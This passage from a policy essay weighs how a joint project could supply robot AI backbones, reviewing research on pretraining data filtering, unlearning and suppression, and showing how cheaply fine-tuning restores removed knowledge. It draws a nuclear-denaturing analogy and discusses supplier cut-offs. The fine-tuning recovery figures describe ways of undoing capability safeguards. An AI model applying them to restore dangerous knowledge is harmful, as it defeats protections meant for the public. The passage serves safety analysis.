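
Robot makers would mostly fine-tune with innocent intentions, but even harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how a model can recover forgotten material when trained on harmless data that does not contain it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text, a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. Robot makers who mix general data into their training might therefore accidentally reverse the project's unlearning, but probably not its filtering.

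Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone trying to restore the knowledge could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing, provided they already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data is the main obstacle, and point out that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

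The effect of filtering a model's training data can be cheap to reverse when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good as before on other proteins. Training the largest model on the removed sequences, which are in a public database, restored its performance for between $47 and $79.

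More thorough filtering lasts longer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent reduction in compute was only about 30 times.

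Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
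| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 |

Suppression made the attack 20 times longer, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. By the 6ND rule, training on them takes

6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP

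or about half a minute on one H100 at 40% of its maximum speed. That figure somewhat understates the protection. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model was still worse at answering medical questions than the model with filtered documents. The advantage over simple filtering also grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion, so a full-sized backbone might resist for longer. Nobody has tested one.

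None of these experiments involved a robot, and few involved images. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method for removing visual knowledge from a model that handles images and text. After the team retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten material, its accuracy on that material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This is more encouraging than most results for text, but an attacker might have more than 20% of the material.

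A joint project would also have to decide which abilities to remove. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. Planning and coding are harder to filter out because a model learns them from all over its data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists removing a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one as an unsolved problem, with attack and defence in computer security as its example. The same problem arises with robots, because the planning ability a robot uses to organise a kitchen clean-up overlaps with the one the project would want to limit.

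Removing knowledge could make a robot less safe. For example, a filter aimed at chemical weapons might remove the information that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, which a cleaning robot should have. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, but were poor at telling one area of medicine from another. A filtered robot might similarly learn to refuse every job involving chemicals without learning which mixtures are dangerous.

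The robot could look the information up, but so could anyone who wanted to misuse it. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models answered dangerous questions well when the relevant text was in the prompt. A planner that can search the web would fill the gaps in its training by finding such text.

Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that might suit a joint project better than filtering. During training, the developer concentrates knowledge of a sensitive subject in a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters before release. One training run produces a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else, so the project would not have to pretrain a second backbone for robotics.

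### Denatured uranium and plutonium

The United States once considered a very similar arrangement for nuclear energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. National operators could run less dangerous facilities, including power reactors, on fuel that the authority had "denatured".

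Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless in a bomb but can still power a reactor. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them requires a large enrichment plant. The board behind the report, chaired by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, hoped that building such a plant would take long enough to give other countries warning.

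Within weeks, in April 1946, the State Department released a statement by a group of Manhattan Project scientists, who cautioned that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe. Denaturing proved less effective for plutonium than for uranium. The standard way to denature plutonium is to leave it in a reactor until it contains more plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. In 1977 the United States disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, although it has never published the plutonium's exact composition.

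Dilution has worked better for uranium, and international safeguards still treat uranium enriched below 20% as much less sensitive. But enriching uranium to 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A reduced backbone has a similar weakness, because the most compute-intensive part of its training is complete and restoring a missing subject takes comparatively little further work.

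The differences from uranium enrichment weaken the case for a reduced backbone. A fine-tuning run that costs under $100 is smaller, faster to set up and easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but they can't detect a copied model this way because the original stays in place. Reduction would protect a backbone best where the missing data is as hard to obtain as an enrichment plant, but data on most subjects is easier to get.

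### Using the weights already released

Letting companies keep their existing backbones requires no servers, special chips or filters, and gives nobody access to anything new. Most existing licences allow this, and it suits movement control, which often gains little from a newer VLM.

The project would have no control over these models, so it could not make every user install a correction if researchers found a dangerous fault in Qwen3-VL. Planners would become outdated before the movement models, so robot makers could use old weights for movement and a hosted model for planning. If the connection to the hosted model failed, the robot could finish its current step and wait.

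### The power to cut off a customer

Every arrangement except the last gives the project power over its customers, and a recent dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows how a supplier can use such power. Cursor offered models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership.

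OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner and did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. It cited a contract that it said Twitter had broken after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard practice in the industry. This is another case of the distillation problem, and OpenAI responded by cutting off Cursor, a different company under the same owner.

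Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Cursor had alternatives, and on the day of OpenAI's announcement Anthropic promised it more computing capacity for Claude. Anthropic had itself restricted access for another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to AI Central.

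OpenAI extended access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also covers its newest models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). (SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build.) The agreement includes stronger protections for how the models and their outputs are used, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that neither company has explained what they are. Clubic also reports TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its planned stock-market listing.

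A robot maker in Cursor's position would be worse off under a joint project, because it would have no second supplier of new models and a public monopoly might not need the company's money enough to reconsider. Eleven weeks' notice would also be very short for a company that has to retrain its robots and repeat their safety tests. If the project hosted the model that checked commands for danger, a cut-off would leave the robots either idle or less safe.

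### Arguments over licensing

Supporters of a licensed supply can argue that a hosted supervisor as strong as Gemini 4 Argon would judge commands better than old weights could. The project could also offer every robot maker the same terms, whereas Google now chooses its partners. Forethought's outline would partly achieve this by letting countries outside the project buy access if they follow its rules.

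A supplier that hosts the backbone can also watch for misuse and correct faults for everyone at once. The 1946 report made a related argument about nuclear energy: inspectors with no other job would fall behind the people they were inspecting, while an authority that did its own development would understand the technology well enough to recognize cheating. Similarly, a project that built backbones for robots could better judge whether a robot maker's requests fit its work, for example if it asked a million chemistry questions.

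Companies object mostly to dependence. A hosted backbone would expose a company's methods to the project, which was one of Brett Adcock's worries about OpenAI. Truell's complaint applies to any supplier that can change its mind. The project would also cause delays, because it would have to approve customers, fine-tune models for them and perhaps get several governments to agree before changing its terms. A small robotics company could run out of money while it waited.

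Governments may object more strongly than companies. When the United States presented a version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to the United Nations in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it expected America and its allies to control the proposed international authority. In the 1970s, Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company based in France, but it received no enriched uranium from the company after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country that lost access to the backbone its robots relied on because of an unrelated dispute would have a similar reason to train its own.

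As a partial remedy for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A joint project could similarly deposit a copy of its robotics backbone with a neutral operator, which would run it for existing customers if the project cut them off for reasons unrelated to safety. The operator would need enough processors to serve every affected robot at short notice, and there would be one more copy of the weights to guard.
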